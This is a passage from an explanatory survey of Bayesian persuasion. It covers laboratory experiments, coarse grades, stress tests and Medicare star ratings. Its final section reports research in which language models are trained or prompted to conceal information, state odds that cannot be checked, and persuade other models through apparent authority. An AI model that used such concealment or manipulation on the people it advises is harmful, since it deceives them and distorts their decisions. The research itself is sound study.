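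Decision-makers were also far from Bayesian in other ways. Fréchette and colleagues' supplement (2022) reports a simpler game with full commitment, played by 70 students, in which the only messages were "red" and "blue". When the correct posterior for red was above one half, decision-makers guessed red 57% of the time, whereas a Bayesian would always guess red. When it was below one half, they guessed red 11% of the time. The colour of the message also mattered in itself. At posteriors of at least one half, they guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red", but only 38% if it was "blue".

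Their guesses were still fairly systematic. Nearly nine in ten decision-makers made more than 80% of their guesses as if they had a personal cutoff, guessing red whenever the posterior exceeded it. Only a quarter had cutoffs within five percentage points of the one a Bayesian's guesses would have implied. Some wanted much stronger evidence than they needed, and others guessed red on too little evidence.

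Nguyen's decision-makers did much better, following the theory in 91% of rounds. Their task may have been easier because they could count how many cards in the red envelopes were red, while decision-makers in the urn game had to combine the prior with two percentages.

When people have different cutoffs, slightly stronger evidence persuades more of them, so the expert's expected payoff rises gradually with the posterior instead of jumping at one half. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that, with full commitment, the best reply to these decision-makers had an informativeness of 0.60 for experts who could lie and 0.75 for those who could not. Partial disclosure still earned experts more than full disclosure, which earned them more than none, so the theory's main lesson held even though the audience violated one of its assumptions.

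Experts who could not lie averaged 0.77, very close to the estimated best reply, although the theoretical optimum was 0.50. Experts who could lie averaged 0.34, below their estimated best reply of 0.60. Some of this error came from the complexity of the task. In the simpler two-message game, their average rose to 0.41, and the share of choices close to the best reply rose from 44% to 63.5%.

Lu suggested that Nguyen could test whether experts behave differently when a computer makes the guesses. Fréchette and colleagues considered this for their own game but decided against it. They think that experts' expectations about how real people will interpret a message are central to how experts communicate, and that students might not understand an explanation of how a Bayesian program guesses.

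### A decision-maker who wants stronger evidence

The prosecutor should reveal more to a judge with a higher standard of proof. Fréchette and colleagues tested this prediction with another 72 students, in a game with full commitment where experts could lie. The decision-maker still earned $2 for correctly guessing blue, but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so she should now guess red only if its probability is at least 3/4. The expert's best rule is to report "red" for one in six blue balls, instead of one in two.

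Experts did reveal more. The difference between the average posterior for red when the ball was red and when it was blue rose from 0.30 to 0.42, less than the predicted rise from 0.25 to 0.63. A sizeable minority of experts still used rules that would have persuaded a Bayesian in the original game but revealed too little to do so in this one.

This is useful evidence because the expert's task is equally complicated in both games, so experts can't be behaving differently at different levels of commitment merely because some versions are harder to understand.

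### Payments, resentment and larger groups

The model rules out payments, but a real expert may be able to choose between informing people and paying them. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019) compared the two in the laboratory. According to Fréchette and colleagues, experts kept more of the gains when they used information than when they used payments, and on average their disclosure rules were close to the theoretical best. The design was very simple and built parts of the theoretical solution into the subjects' tasks, so it tested less of the expert's reasoning than the urn game did.

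Resentment is a more awkward problem for the expert. The prosecutor's best rule leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so she can punish him for telling her so little by acquitting, without making herself worse off. Au and Li (2018) added reciprocity, the wish to return kind or unkind treatment, to the model and tested it. According to Fréchette and colleagues, Au and Li's experts chose the decision-maker's posteriors directly, so she did not have to use Bayes' rule, and the results still departed from the standard theory. Mistakes in applying the rule therefore cannot explain the departure. Lu notes that some of Nguyen's decision-makers may also have been punishing experts who chose uninformative rules.

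Other experiments have involved more than two players. In the experiment with competing experts mentioned in the previous section, the decision-maker learned more and earned more with two experts than with one.

Another experiment compared public and private messages from an expert to an audience whose members' payoffs depended on one another's actions. When members gained from acting together, public messages persuaded best, as the theory predicts. When each member gained more from acting if the others did not, the theory predicted that private messages would persuade better, but public ones worked just as well. Experts noticed how well public messages worked and used them more often.

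### When a checker flags false messages

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler added a fact-checker to the urn game. The expert chooses how often to tell the truth about a red ball and about a blue one. If the message is false, the computer flags it with a fixed probability of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. The decision-maker sees the expert's rule, the message and any flag before she guesses. The researchers recruited 240 students at Utah State University, 60 for each flagging rate, and each student played 20 paid rounds.

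In theory, the expert can often cancel out the computer's flags by lying more. Without flags, the expert does best by calling half of the blue balls red. If the computer flags a quarter of the lies, the expert can call two thirds of the blue balls red, and half of all blue balls will still produce an unflagged "red". If it flags half of the lies, the expert can get the same share by calling every blue ball red. In each case the expert wins two thirds of the rounds, and the decision-maker is no better off than without flags.

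*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) shows more generally that the expert lies more as detection improves. As long as detection is weak enough, improving it changes neither side's payoff. With better detection, the expert may even tell lies that seem to go against its own interest.

At the 75% rate, for example, calling every blue ball red is no longer enough to offset the flags, so the expert should also call some red balls blue. If the computer flags such a message, the decision-maker knows that the ball is red, which suits the expert. If it doesn't, "blue" is ambiguous enough that she may as well guess red. Even then, the expert can win only about 53% of rounds, so the checker should do some good at this rate.

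Contrary to this prediction, Samad and Rentschler found no meaningful change in how often students in the expert role lied as the flagging rate rose. Decision-makers took the flags into account, and more of them guessed red when the rule, the message and the flag together made red more likely. Fact-checking therefore helped them at rates where the theory says it should not. For example, if experts still called half of the blue balls red and the computer flagged half of those lies, a Bayesian decision-maker would be right 83% of the time, compared with 67% without flags.

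Samad and Rentschler think the experts' behaviour fits a dislike of lying, but they also suggest that experts may be less sophisticated than the theory assumes, or may not expect decision-makers to be Bayesian. Commitment blindness could also explain the behaviour, because an expert who already calls every blue ball red cannot lie about them more often, whatever the flagging rate.

People could also lie less because they misjudge what persuades others. In a survey experiment reported in *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), participants consistently expected true messages to be more persuasive than lies. In two laboratory experiments, participants who recorded true and false video messages about news events wrongly expected the true ones to persuade better. They were not choosing a binding rule, so this is only indirect evidence about the fact-checking game. But an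 expert who held the same belief would see little reason to respond to a stricter checker by lying more.

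## Disclosure rules observed in schools, banks and health insurance

Outside the laboratory, researchers must infer the prior and both parties' payoffs, and ask whether anything binds an institution to its disclosure rule. Schools, bank supervisors and health agencies are natural cases to study because each applies one rule to many students, banks or insurance plans. Many economic models show that such a rule would be best for an expert with certain goals. Far fewer studies measure how people respond to a real rule or test whether the institution chose it for the reasons the model assumes.

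### Coarse school grades

The school in the earlier examples faced employers with a fixed hiring standard. In *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2010), many schools compete for a fixed supply of jobs. Each school is an expert that wants the average job its graduates get to be as desirable as possible. Employers are the decision-makers, and the best jobs go to the students with the highest expected ability.

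In one of their examples, the desirability of jobs is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Students' ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at half of the schools and from 0 to 50 at the other half. If every school fully reveals its students' abilities, a student of ability 50 ranks above three quarters of all students and gets a job of desirability 75. Below ability 50, each extra point of ability improves the job by 1.5 points, and above it by only half a point.

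This makes the school's payoff concave in expected ability, so a school with the full range of students gains by hiding information. Its graduates get jobs with an average desirability of 62.5 under full disclosure. If it alone stopped reporting grades, employers would expect each of its students to have ability 50, and all would get jobs of desirability 75.

The other schools have the same incentive, so this gain does not last. In equilibrium, the schools with the full range blur their grades until no student has an expected ability above 75. Job desirability then rises in a straight line with expected ability, and no school gains by revealing more or less. The average job at the schools with the full range is 66.7. Because the supply of jobs is fixed, their gain comes at the expense of the weaker schools, where the average falls from 37.5 to 33.3.

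Ostrovsky and Schwarz assume that schools can commit to their grading rules but do not consider the assumption critical. An employer who sees many applicants from a school each year knows roughly how able its students are and how it distributes grades, so the school cannot fool the employer by giving everyone an A. The outcome with commitment is still an equilibrium without it, though only one of many.

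Schools withhold information about their students' performance. Ostrovsky and Schwarz report that nearly 40% of US high schools do not tell colleges how their students rank in the class. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology leaves pluses and minuses off its official transcripts. At Harvard, the share of A and A− grades rose to nearly half, which made it harder to tell good students from excellent ones.

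These facts are consistent with the model but are not a test of it, partly because it is unclear whether the schools chose these practices to help their graduates. At Stanford's business school, students follow a norm of not telling employers their grades, and the school has no disclosure policy. Harvard's grades may have become less informative by accident.

A certifier may also use coarse grades to inform the public as fully as possible. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) show in *Coarse Grades* that pass-fail grading can do this better than exact scores, because candidates of middling quality are more willing to apply for a certificate. Ostrovsky and Schwarz's theory offers a possible way to test between the two explanations. If all employers could adjust wages freely, pay would rise faster and faster with ability, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. This suggests that grades should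 be more informative where graduates enter jobs with flexible pay.

In the theoretical model of Boleslavsky and Cotton (2015), *Grading Standards and Education Quality*, schools also choose how much to invest in teaching. When grades are less informative, employers rely more on what they know about the school's quality, so schools have more reason to improve it. Employers can be better off than if they saw each graduate's ability perfectly.

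There is evidence that grading affects students' ability, which Ostrovsky and Schwarz treat as fixed. *Making the Grade* uses records of eighth- and ninth-grade algebra classes from 2006 to 2016, and finds that students of stricter graders learned more in that class and in later mathematics classes. The study concerns individual teachers' strictness, and does not address why schools hide information from employers.

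### Bank stress tests

In a stress test, a bank supervisor estimates how each bank would cope with a severe downturn. The supervisor is the expert, and investors are the decision-makers. Kamenica lists Goldstein and Leitner (2018) among the applications of Bayesian persuasion to stress tests, and notes that a planner might make everyone better off by revealing only part of what it knows about banks' solvency.

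An example shows why partial disclosure could help. Suppose a bank survives only if it can sell its assets for at least 1. A sound bank's assets are worth 1.4 and a weak bank's 0.4. Investors cannot tell the banks apart and pay what they expect the assets to be worth. The supervisor wants as many banks as possible to survive.

| Disclosure rule | Banks saved if 50 of 100 are sound | Banks saved if 70 of 100 are sound |
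|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Reveal everything | 50 | 70 |
| Best rule | 83 | 100 |

If 50 of the 100 banks are sound, investors with no further information pay 0.9 for each bank's assets, and every bank fails. The best rule passes all 50 sound banks and 33 of the weak ones. The assets of these 83 banks are worth just over 1 on average. This is the same as the prosecutor's rule, except that investors pay a fair price and so lose nothing on average. If 70 banks are sound, the average value is already 1.1, and the supervisor should disclose nothing.

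When only half of the banks are sound, the supervisor has the same commitment problem as the prosecutor. Once it has the results, it would rather pass the other 17 weak banks too, and investors who expect this will pay too little to save any bank. A published method and outside checks could bind the supervisor, but a method that treats identical banks differently would be hard to defend. If banks varied in how sound they were, the supervisor could use a cutoff instead of randomizing, as the prosecutor could when defendants varied in how guilty they were.

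The argument shows only that a supervisor could have good reason to withhold information. To test whether a real supervisor does this as the model predicts, researchers would need its private findings about the banks as well as the published results. In the example, the model predicts that two fifths of the banks that passed were weak.

### Star ratings for health insurance

Medicare is the US public health insurance system for retired and disabled people. In 2022, 48% of the 65 million people eligible had a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) rates these plans from one to five stars, in half-star steps. It bases each rating on a weighted average of scores on more than 60 measures of quality, such as hospital readmissions and cancer screening.

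CMS is the expert, a plan's quality is the state, and people choosing a plan are the decision-makers. CMS's commitment to a rating formula is unusually easy to check. In the working paper *Quality Disclosure and Regulation*, Vatter (2022) reconstructed the formula from a decade of CMS announcements and reproduced the published ratings exactly. However, CMS changes the formula from year to year, so each commitment is short-lived.

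These changes let Vatter estimate how people respond to the rule. All else equal, new members are about 20% more likely to choose a five-star plan than a two-star one. The appeal of a given number of stars also varies with the weights in the formula, which suggests that people have some idea of what the stars mean, as assumed in the model.

Insurers also respond to the scoring formula. When CMS added a new measure, plans that would have scored two stars on it closed about 30% of the gap to the five-star threshold within a year, and plans that would have scored three stars closed about 19% of theirs. The basic model assumes instead that the disclosure rule has no effect on the state.

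Vatter estimates that incomplete information about quality costs the average member $186 a year, or about three monthly premiums. Nearly all of this loss arises because the stars rank plans in a different order than consumers would. Very little arises because different plans receive the same rating. About 22% of plans have a lower-rated rival that consumers would prefer on quality. CMS gives more weight than consumers do to the management of chronic conditions, and less to the quality of hospitals and doctors.

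Vatter then computes a better rule with five levels, which uses weights closer to consumers' preferences and puts all plans of low or middling quality in the bottom level. At existing quality, 63% of insurers' contracts (groups of plans that share a rating) would get one star, falling to 27% after insurers improved their plans in response. The table gives the estimated gain in consumers' welfare plus insurers' profits compared with the existing stars, in dollars per Medicare member per year.

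| | Only information changes | Prices also adjust | Prices and quality adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vatter's five-level rule | 259 | 234 | 669 |
| Full information | 428 | 370 | 625 |

Full information is clearly better if quality is fixed, but insurers in concentrated markets tend to invest too little in quality even when consumers know everything. A high threshold for the second star takes customers away from poor plans, giving insurers a reason to reach it. Consumers who know the threshold can then infer a plan's quality fairly well from its stars. In the published version, Vatter (2025) puts the total gain at 3.7 monthly premiums and finds that a simple pass-fail certificate would achieve 98% of this welfare.

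These numbers are estimates of how a market would respond to a different rule, and they depend on Vatter's model. They don't test whether CMS chose its rule optimally, because Vatter never assumes that it did. If CMS wanted what Vatter's designer wants, it would have chosen a different rule. Vatter calculates that, to justify its emphasis on chronic conditions in 2015, CMS would have to value the small resulting improvement at $14 billion a year. A subsidy would achieve that improvement for less money if each dollar produced more than five cents of investment. Alternatively, CMS may be very cautious, since its weights are nearly the best available to a regulator who doesn't know what consumers value, can't change what they believe and wants to guard against the worst case.

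Vatter's designer also differs from the prosecutor in caring about the decision-makers. In a brief for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), *What's behind that five-star rating?* (2023), Vatter argues that consumers will believe scores only if the scorer's interests don't conflict with their own. This condition matters most where commitment is weak, since a binding rule can make even an expert with conflicting interests credible.

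The star ratings also affect how much insurers are paid. Plans with at least four stars receive payments 5% higher, or 10% higher in some counties, according to *Employer Plans in Medicare Advantage* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB). These bonuses came to about $13 billion in 2023. Insurers may therefore have improved newly scored measures partly to earn bonuses, not only to attract informed customers. Fioretti and Wang (2020), in *Performance Pay in Insurance Markets*, found that highly rated insurers also responded to the bonuses by attracting healthier members, since the ratings do not adjust for members' health.

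Arnold Ventures' *Medicare Advantage* (2026), a policy brief that calls for reform, argues that there is little evidence that the bonus program has improved quality or helps people choose a plan. Vatter's estimates show that people do use the stars, but that the stars often lead them to choose the wrong plan.

### A test that does not require the expert's goals

Whether CMS's rule looks mistaken, paternalistic or cautious depends on what CMS wants. Most field studies would also have difficulty interpreting a disclosure rule without knowing the expert's objective. *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model with Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) estimates people's choices under persuasion but leaves out the expert's objective because it is hard to formulate.

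*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2026) proposes a test of whether an expert with some set of goals could have produced the data. The researcher must know the prior, the decision-maker's payoffs and how often the decision-maker takes each action in each state, preferably for several menus of actions. The researcher does not need to see the messages or know that an expert exists.

The first condition, *No Improving Action Switches*, requires each action the decision-maker takes to be her best choice given the probability of each state when she takes it. The researcher calculates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. The condition is the obedience constraint applied to observed behaviour.

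The second condition, *No Balanced Prior/Outer Point Signals*, concerns the expert. Mensch assumes that an expert reveals information only if the expert strictly gains by doing so, because almost any data would be consistent with an expert who was indifferent to everything. An expert who gains from persuasion never does best by leaving the decision-maker's belief at the prior. The researcher therefore looks for another Bayes-plausible set of posteriors that would lead the decision-maker to take each action as often in each state as she does in the data, averaged over the menus, but would sometimes leave her belief at the prior. If such a set exists, the data fail the test.

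The judge, with her prior of 0.3 and her threshold of 0.5, shows how this works. Suppose a researcher knows which defendants were really guilty and sees one of these three patterns of verdicts:

| Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Beliefs at acquittal and conviction | Fits some expert? | Fits an expert who cares only about verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 0 and 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
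| 83% | 36% | 0.1 and 0.5 | No | No |
| 100% | 0% | 0 and 1 | Yes | No |

All three patterns meet the first condition. In the second row, the judge acquits when a message lowers her belief to 0.1. An expert could replace that message with two others, one sent two thirds of the time that lowers her belief to 0, and one sent otherwise that leaves it at the prior of 0.3. She would acquit after either, so the verdicts in each state and the expert's payoff would stay the same, whatever the expert's goals. But the expert could then gain by persuading her in the cases where her belief stays at the prior. The original rule therefore cannot be the best for any expert who gains from persuasion.

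The third row fits an expert who wants just verdicts, but not the prosecutor. Mensch gives a stricter test for experts who care only about the action: the alternative posteriors need only preserve how often the decision-maker takes each action. The judge would still convict 30% of defendants if she had a posterior of 0.5 in 30% of cases, stayed at the prior in 50% and had a posterior of 0 in the other 20%. An expert who cared only about verdicts would be equally happy with this and could then improve on it.

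Data from several menus can fail the test even if the data from each menu pass separately. The conditions are linear inequalities, so a computer can check them quickly when there are few states, but the number of beliefs to check may grow very fast with the number of states. The test can also distinguish persuasion from *rational inattention*, in which the decision-maker herself chooses how much costly information to gather. Mensch gives examples of data that fit only persuasion and data that fit only rational inattention.

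Mensch describes the evidence from outside the laboratory as "quite sparse" and cites two studies, Vatter's and one by Hopenhayn and Saeedi (2026) on coarse ratings. Both studies assume particular mathematical forms for the problem they estimate and consider only rules that group neighbouring levels of quality. Mensch's own test avoids assumptions about the expert's preferences, but its data requirements are demanding, and he illustrates it with constructed examples. Medicare's star ratings come fairly close to meeting those requirements, since CMS measures quality and publishes enrolment. Researchers would still have to estimate what consumers value and allow for insurers changing their quality in response to the rule.

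## Experiments with language models

In the studies described so far, a message was a coloured envelope, a single word, a grade or a number of stars. Language models can write and read messages in ordinary prose, so researchers now use them as experts, decision-makers and tools for designing disclosure rules. The messages are more realistic, but most of these experiments don't meet all of the theory's assumptions. Often the expert isn't bound to a disclosure rule and the decision-maker follows Bayes' rule only roughly. The party to be persuaded is also usually another model.

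*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), an honesty benchmark, treats language models' advice as cheap talk because a model usually answers after it has seen the relevant facts and cannot commit to a disclosure rule that outsiders can verify.

One of the benchmark's cases shows how much commitment matters. The state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The decision-maker wants her action to match the state, and the adviser wants her action to be 0.12 higher. Under cheap talk, where the adviser can't commit, the most it can credibly tell her is whether the state is above or below 0.26, and she then chooses 0.63 or 0.13. When the state is exactly 0.26, the adviser would like her to choose 0.38, which is halfway between those two actions, so it is indifferent between the two messages.

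If the same adviser could commit, it would reveal the state exactly, like the lobbyist whose ideal policy closely followed the facts. Its own expected squared error would fall from about 0.05 to 0.014.

### A small model that advises a larger one

An early attempt to apply Bayesian persuasion to language models involved no conflict of interest. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, wanted to improve large models without retraining them. For each mathematics or programming problem, a model wrote seven hints about different aspects of the solution. A small adviser model, either GPT-2 or Phi-2, learned which hints made a correct answer more likely. The table gives the average share of problems solved by the eleven models that received the hints.

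| Hints shown | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 7.1% | 30.6% |
| All seven | 40.8% | 11.6% | 29.2% |
| One at random | 43.5% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| One guided by GPT-2 | 47.6% | 11.2% | 32.5% |
| One guided by Phi-2 | 53.2% | 12.7% | 35.6% |

Bai and colleagues report that Phi-2 improved results in competition mathematics by 39%, or 3.6 percentage points, relative to a random hint.

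The larger model receives only the problem and a hint, not the adviser's rule, which the formal description assumes is announced. The results also conflict with the assumption that the larger model updates by Bayes' rule. Showing all seven hints lowered Phi-2's own score in school mathematics from 56% to 41%, whereas a Bayesian would have ignored any hints that did not help. Bai and colleagues suggest that too much information scatters a model's attention.

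The method therefore shows that a small model can learn to pick useful hints, which is closer to the feature-highlighting algorithm discussed earlier than to persuasion. Later researchers also had one model influence another, but they gave the models different goals and let them communicate in prose.

### Putting the disclosure rule into the prompt

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns standard examples from the theory into games between language models. In one, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor wants every student hired. In the standard model, the professor recommends all the strong students and half of the weak ones, and the employer hires two thirds of the class. In the language-model version, the state is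 a written description of a student, and the message is a full letter.

Li and colleagues write the disclosure rule as instructions in the professor model's prompt, for example on how much detail to give about the student's background. They copy these instructions into the prompt of the employer model, which can then take them into account when it reads the letter.

A search procedure then improves both models' instructions:

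1. Start with one instruction for each side.
2. Run the two models to estimate what each pair of instructions earns them.
3. Solve the resulting game to find how often each side should use each of its instructions.
4. Ask a language model to propose a better instruction for each side, and repeat until it finds nothing new.

The procedure also penalizes recommendations that the employer would do better to ignore, as a rough substitute for the obedience constraint.

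Li and colleagues found that the models, whose developers had trained them to behave well, had difficulty hiding information. The researchers therefore had another model score how well each letter concealed the truth, and used the score as feedback for revising the letter. The games show what models can do when a designer pushes them to conceal information, but provide little evidence of what they do unprompted.

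To compare the results with theory, Li and colleagues reduced each letter to "recommend" or "do not recommend". They report that their method reproduced the standard results for three simplified games, about recommendation letters, a courtroom and police patrols. In their courtroom game, unlike the original, the prosecutor selects from existing evidence instead of designing an investigation, which brings the game closer to verifiable disclosure.

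The commitment in these games is partly real, since the employer model's prompt includes the instructions that the professor model actually received. But an instruction to be vague about weaknesses does not fix the probability of any particular letter, so the employer model has to estimate how the professor model will follow it and cannot apply Bayes' rule exactly. The commitment also depends on the researchers, who write both prompts. An employer outside the experiment could not check the professor model's instructions.

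### An expert that announces its own odds

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the copied instructions and has the expert state its rule during the conversation. For example, a car seller might tell the buyer that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance he will lie about it. He then says that the car is good and explains why she should buy it.

Suppose the buyer initially thinks there is a 45% chance that the car is good. If she believes the stated odds, the seller's praise raises this to

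0.45 / (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.8),

or just over 50%. If she needs at least even odds to buy, she buys.

But a seller who praises every bad car would announce the same odds. The buyer cannot tell from the conversation which kind of seller he is, so the announcement is itself cheap talk. A buyer who understood this would stay at 45% and refuse.

He and colleagues tested the method on everyday persuasion tasks, such as convincing someone to take up vertical farming. The table shows how often the decision-maker accepted in a test of 1,000 scenarios with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the expert. The decision-makers were language models that had received an explanation of Bayesian persuasion.

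| Expert's method | Expert receives the prior and payoffs | Expert must infer them |
|---|---|---|
| States odds and shows calculations | 98% | 89% |
| States odds in everyday language | 85% | 98% |
| Makes a simple appeal | 21% | 62% |
| Uses classical rhetoric and strategy | 38% | 74% |

Stating odds clearly persuaded these models, but the acceptance rate does not show whether the experts' messages matched the odds they had announced. Bayes plausibility limits how often an expert who follows the stated rule can succeed, as it did for the prosecutor. Acceptance rates near 98% would therefore require decision-makers who were already almost convinced, scenarios that mostly contained good news, or messages more favourable than the stated odds allowed.

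He and colleagues also tested whether the calculations persuaded because they were correct, by replacing them with wrong ones or with ones in the same format that had no bearing on the decision. Decision-makers who knew about Bayesian persuasion accepted 80% of the time with correct calculations, 56% with wrong ones and 75% with irrelevant ones. The rates for those who did not know about it were 55%, 26% and 47%. The models detected errors, but irrelevant calculations kept most of the advantage that correct ones had over wrong ones. He and colleagues conclude that much of the effect may come from an appearance of authority.

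The decision-makers' response to higher stakes also depended on the expert's wording. When the researchers tripled the loss from wrongly accepting, acceptance fell from 96% to 31% if the expert showed calculations, but only from 58% to 50% if it used everyday language. He and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the strength of the narrative. It looks like a failure to weigh costs against probabilities, which the decision-makers were supposed to do. Small models were especially likely to accept whatever the expert proposed.

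Small models could also learn the method. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, persuaded 51% of the time when it showed calculations. After training on about 1,700 of DeepSeek-V3.1's successful dialogues, it persuaded 95% of the time, nearly as often as DeepSeek-V3.1.

People took part in the study only as judges of the messages. Twenty-five AI researchers compared pairs of messages without knowing which method had produced them, and 63% of the time they preferred those that stated odds. They liked the everyday version best, while language models judging the same messages leaned more towards the calculations. Some of the researchers said the calculations seemed authoritative even when they had not checked them.

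### Do stronger models persuade more?

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) compares models of different strength in the role of the expert. The expert argues for a claim taken from an online debate or a similar source, and the decision-maker, Llama-3.1-8B, rates its position on the claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The expert's gain is the average rise in this rating over 475 cases, after either one message or three rounds of conversation.

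| Expert | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Stronger models gained more, and the difference widened over several rounds. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the table doesn't show how much current models would gain.

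Cheng and You also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, rewarding it when it moved the decision-maker towards the claim. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Training also raised its gain with decision-makers it had not trained against, for instance from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with Mistral-7B.

The choice of decision-maker mattered more than the choice of expert. In a single round, the untrained 3B model moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points, five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. A high score may therefore reflect an easily persuaded decision-maker more than a skilful expert.

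The theory describes the setting, but the experiment has no disclosure rule. The expert sees the state before it writes and announces nothing in advance. Cheng and You cite earlier work that found language models to be approximately Bayesian. They also had 45 people, none of whom was the target of the persuasion, review 149 transcripts. The reviewers' ratings indicated that the decision-maker's views moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts.

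The size of the gains gives a stricter test. If a Bayesian rounds her belief to the nearest position on the seven-point scale, each report differs from her belief by at most half a point. Her belief cannot rise on average, so information alone can raise her average score by at most one point. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 1.27 exceeds this limit. The decision-maker either had a wrong prior for these claims or gave one-sided arguments more credit than a Bayesian would.

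Cheng and You find some patterns that fit the theory. Gains were larger when the decision-maker began with medium to high confidence in the claim, and persuasion should help most when the prior makes opinion easy to tip. Larger models also varied their messages more from round to round, which Cheng and You interpret as adaptive disclosure. But they measured this by how similar the messages were in meaning, and a model can vary its arguments without timing or withholding information. The experiment supports the claim that stronger models persuade other models more, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from revealing facts selectively.

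### Making simulated decision-makers more human

A language model that stands in for people should make the same mistakes they do. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether one does, using transcripts from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They divided each trial into pieces of evidence and showed these to a language model in three rounds. After each round, the model estimated how likely the defendant was to be guilty and gave a verdict. A program revealed all the evidence in a fixed order, so no strategic expert chose what the model saw.

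The order in which evidence arrives should not affect a Bayesian's final beliefs. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct posteriors in trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. But models convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, and this bias persisted when the prompt included an instruction to use Bayes' rule.

Cheng and colleagues then put other updating rules into the prompt, including those from the earlier section on biased decision-makers. Under one rule, the model is supposed to keep part of the weight on its prior. When the incriminating evidence came first, this rule cut GPT-5's conviction rate after one round from 87% to 26%, as expected for a judge who underreacts to evidence. But putting a rule's equation in the prompt does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. The conviction rate of GPT-OSS-120B, another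 large model, barely changed, from 93.5% to 97.5%.

Smaller models had more trouble following the equations, so the researchers trained three of them by reinforcement learning. A model received a larger reward the closer its stated belief was to the one the equation required. On 150 test cases, the training reduced the average error by 26.5%.

This training shows that a model can imitate an equation, but not that the equation describes people. To test that, Cheng and colleagues used the real verdicts in 56,623 cases. They estimated how strongly the judge in each court session seemed to weigh the prior and the evidence, and put these estimates into the prompt. With the stronger models, this method matched the real verdicts about 5% to 9% better than asking the model to play a judge. The verdicts cannot show whether a court updated correctly, because nobody knows for certain which defendants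 were guilty.

The simulated decision-makers can also be used to train experts. Models that practised on a mixture of biased and Bayesian decision-makers changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that practised only on Bayesians, even when the decision-maker was GPT-5-mini, which was not used in training. This technique can therefore make persuaders more effective as well as make safety tests more realistic.

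### Shop listings that suit AI buyers

AI systems already choose products for people, and sellers may adapt to them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) looks for signs of this adaptation in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. The paper defines a *mecha-nudge* as a change in how choices are presented that influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people.

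The researchers measured how much a listing's text helps to predict what an AI agent will do. GPT-5-mini first decided whether to select or pass over each product. The researchers then trained one model to predict these decisions from the text and another to predict them without it. The improvement from including the text, measured in bits, is the *machine-usable information*. For a decision that goes each way half the time, the maximum is one bit.

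Listings created before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contained 0.645 bits on average, and later ones contained 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the largest possible increase. The rise was still 0.117 bits after the researchers controlled for price, reviews and other listing features. When they had GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings without changing the facts, the figure rose by only 0.018 bits, so AI-polished prose explains little of the change. Standardized descriptions of medicines showed no rise.

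The researchers also asked people to choose products from the same listings and estimate how well someone else could predict their choices. Human-usable information was 0.015 bits lower in the newer listings, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The changes in the listings made AI decisions more predictable, but not human ones.

Words such as "junk" made it easier to predict that the agent would reject a product, so a more predictable decision is not necessarily a more favourable one. Frey and Ethayarajh found that, among newer listings, those with more machine-usable information had more reviews, a rough sign of higher sales. One extra bit of this information was associated with 15.5% more reviews after they adjusted for the seller and the listing's age. The data cannot show that sellers were trying to influence AI agents, or that doing so caused the change.

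The link to Bayesian persuasion is also loose. Sellers announce no disclosure rule and can exaggerate. Frey and Ethayarajh prove that maximizing machine-usable information solves a version of the persuasion problem, but in that version both parties are rewarded for accurate prediction, so their interests do not conflict.

### Choosing the words as well as the rule

In the standard model, only the probabilities behind a message matter, and its wording has no effect. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds a *framing*, a text that the expert chooses before learning the state and that shifts the decision-maker's prior. The decision-maker then applies Bayes' rule to the message as usual, but from the shifted prior.

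If an opening statement raised the judge's prior from 0.3 to 0.4 while the true share of guilty defendants stayed at 30%, the prosecutor could implicate two thirds of innocent defendants and win 77% of cases. This exceeds the 60% limit, which holds only if the judge starts from the correct prior.

Choosing the wording is risky if the rule is already fixed. Under his original rule, the prosecutor wins nothing if the wording lowers the judge's prior even slightly below 0.3. If he can choose the wording and the rule together, his best payoff changes gradually with the induced prior, from 77% at 0.40 to 75% at 0.39. He must still leave a margin for error in case the wording works less well than he expects.

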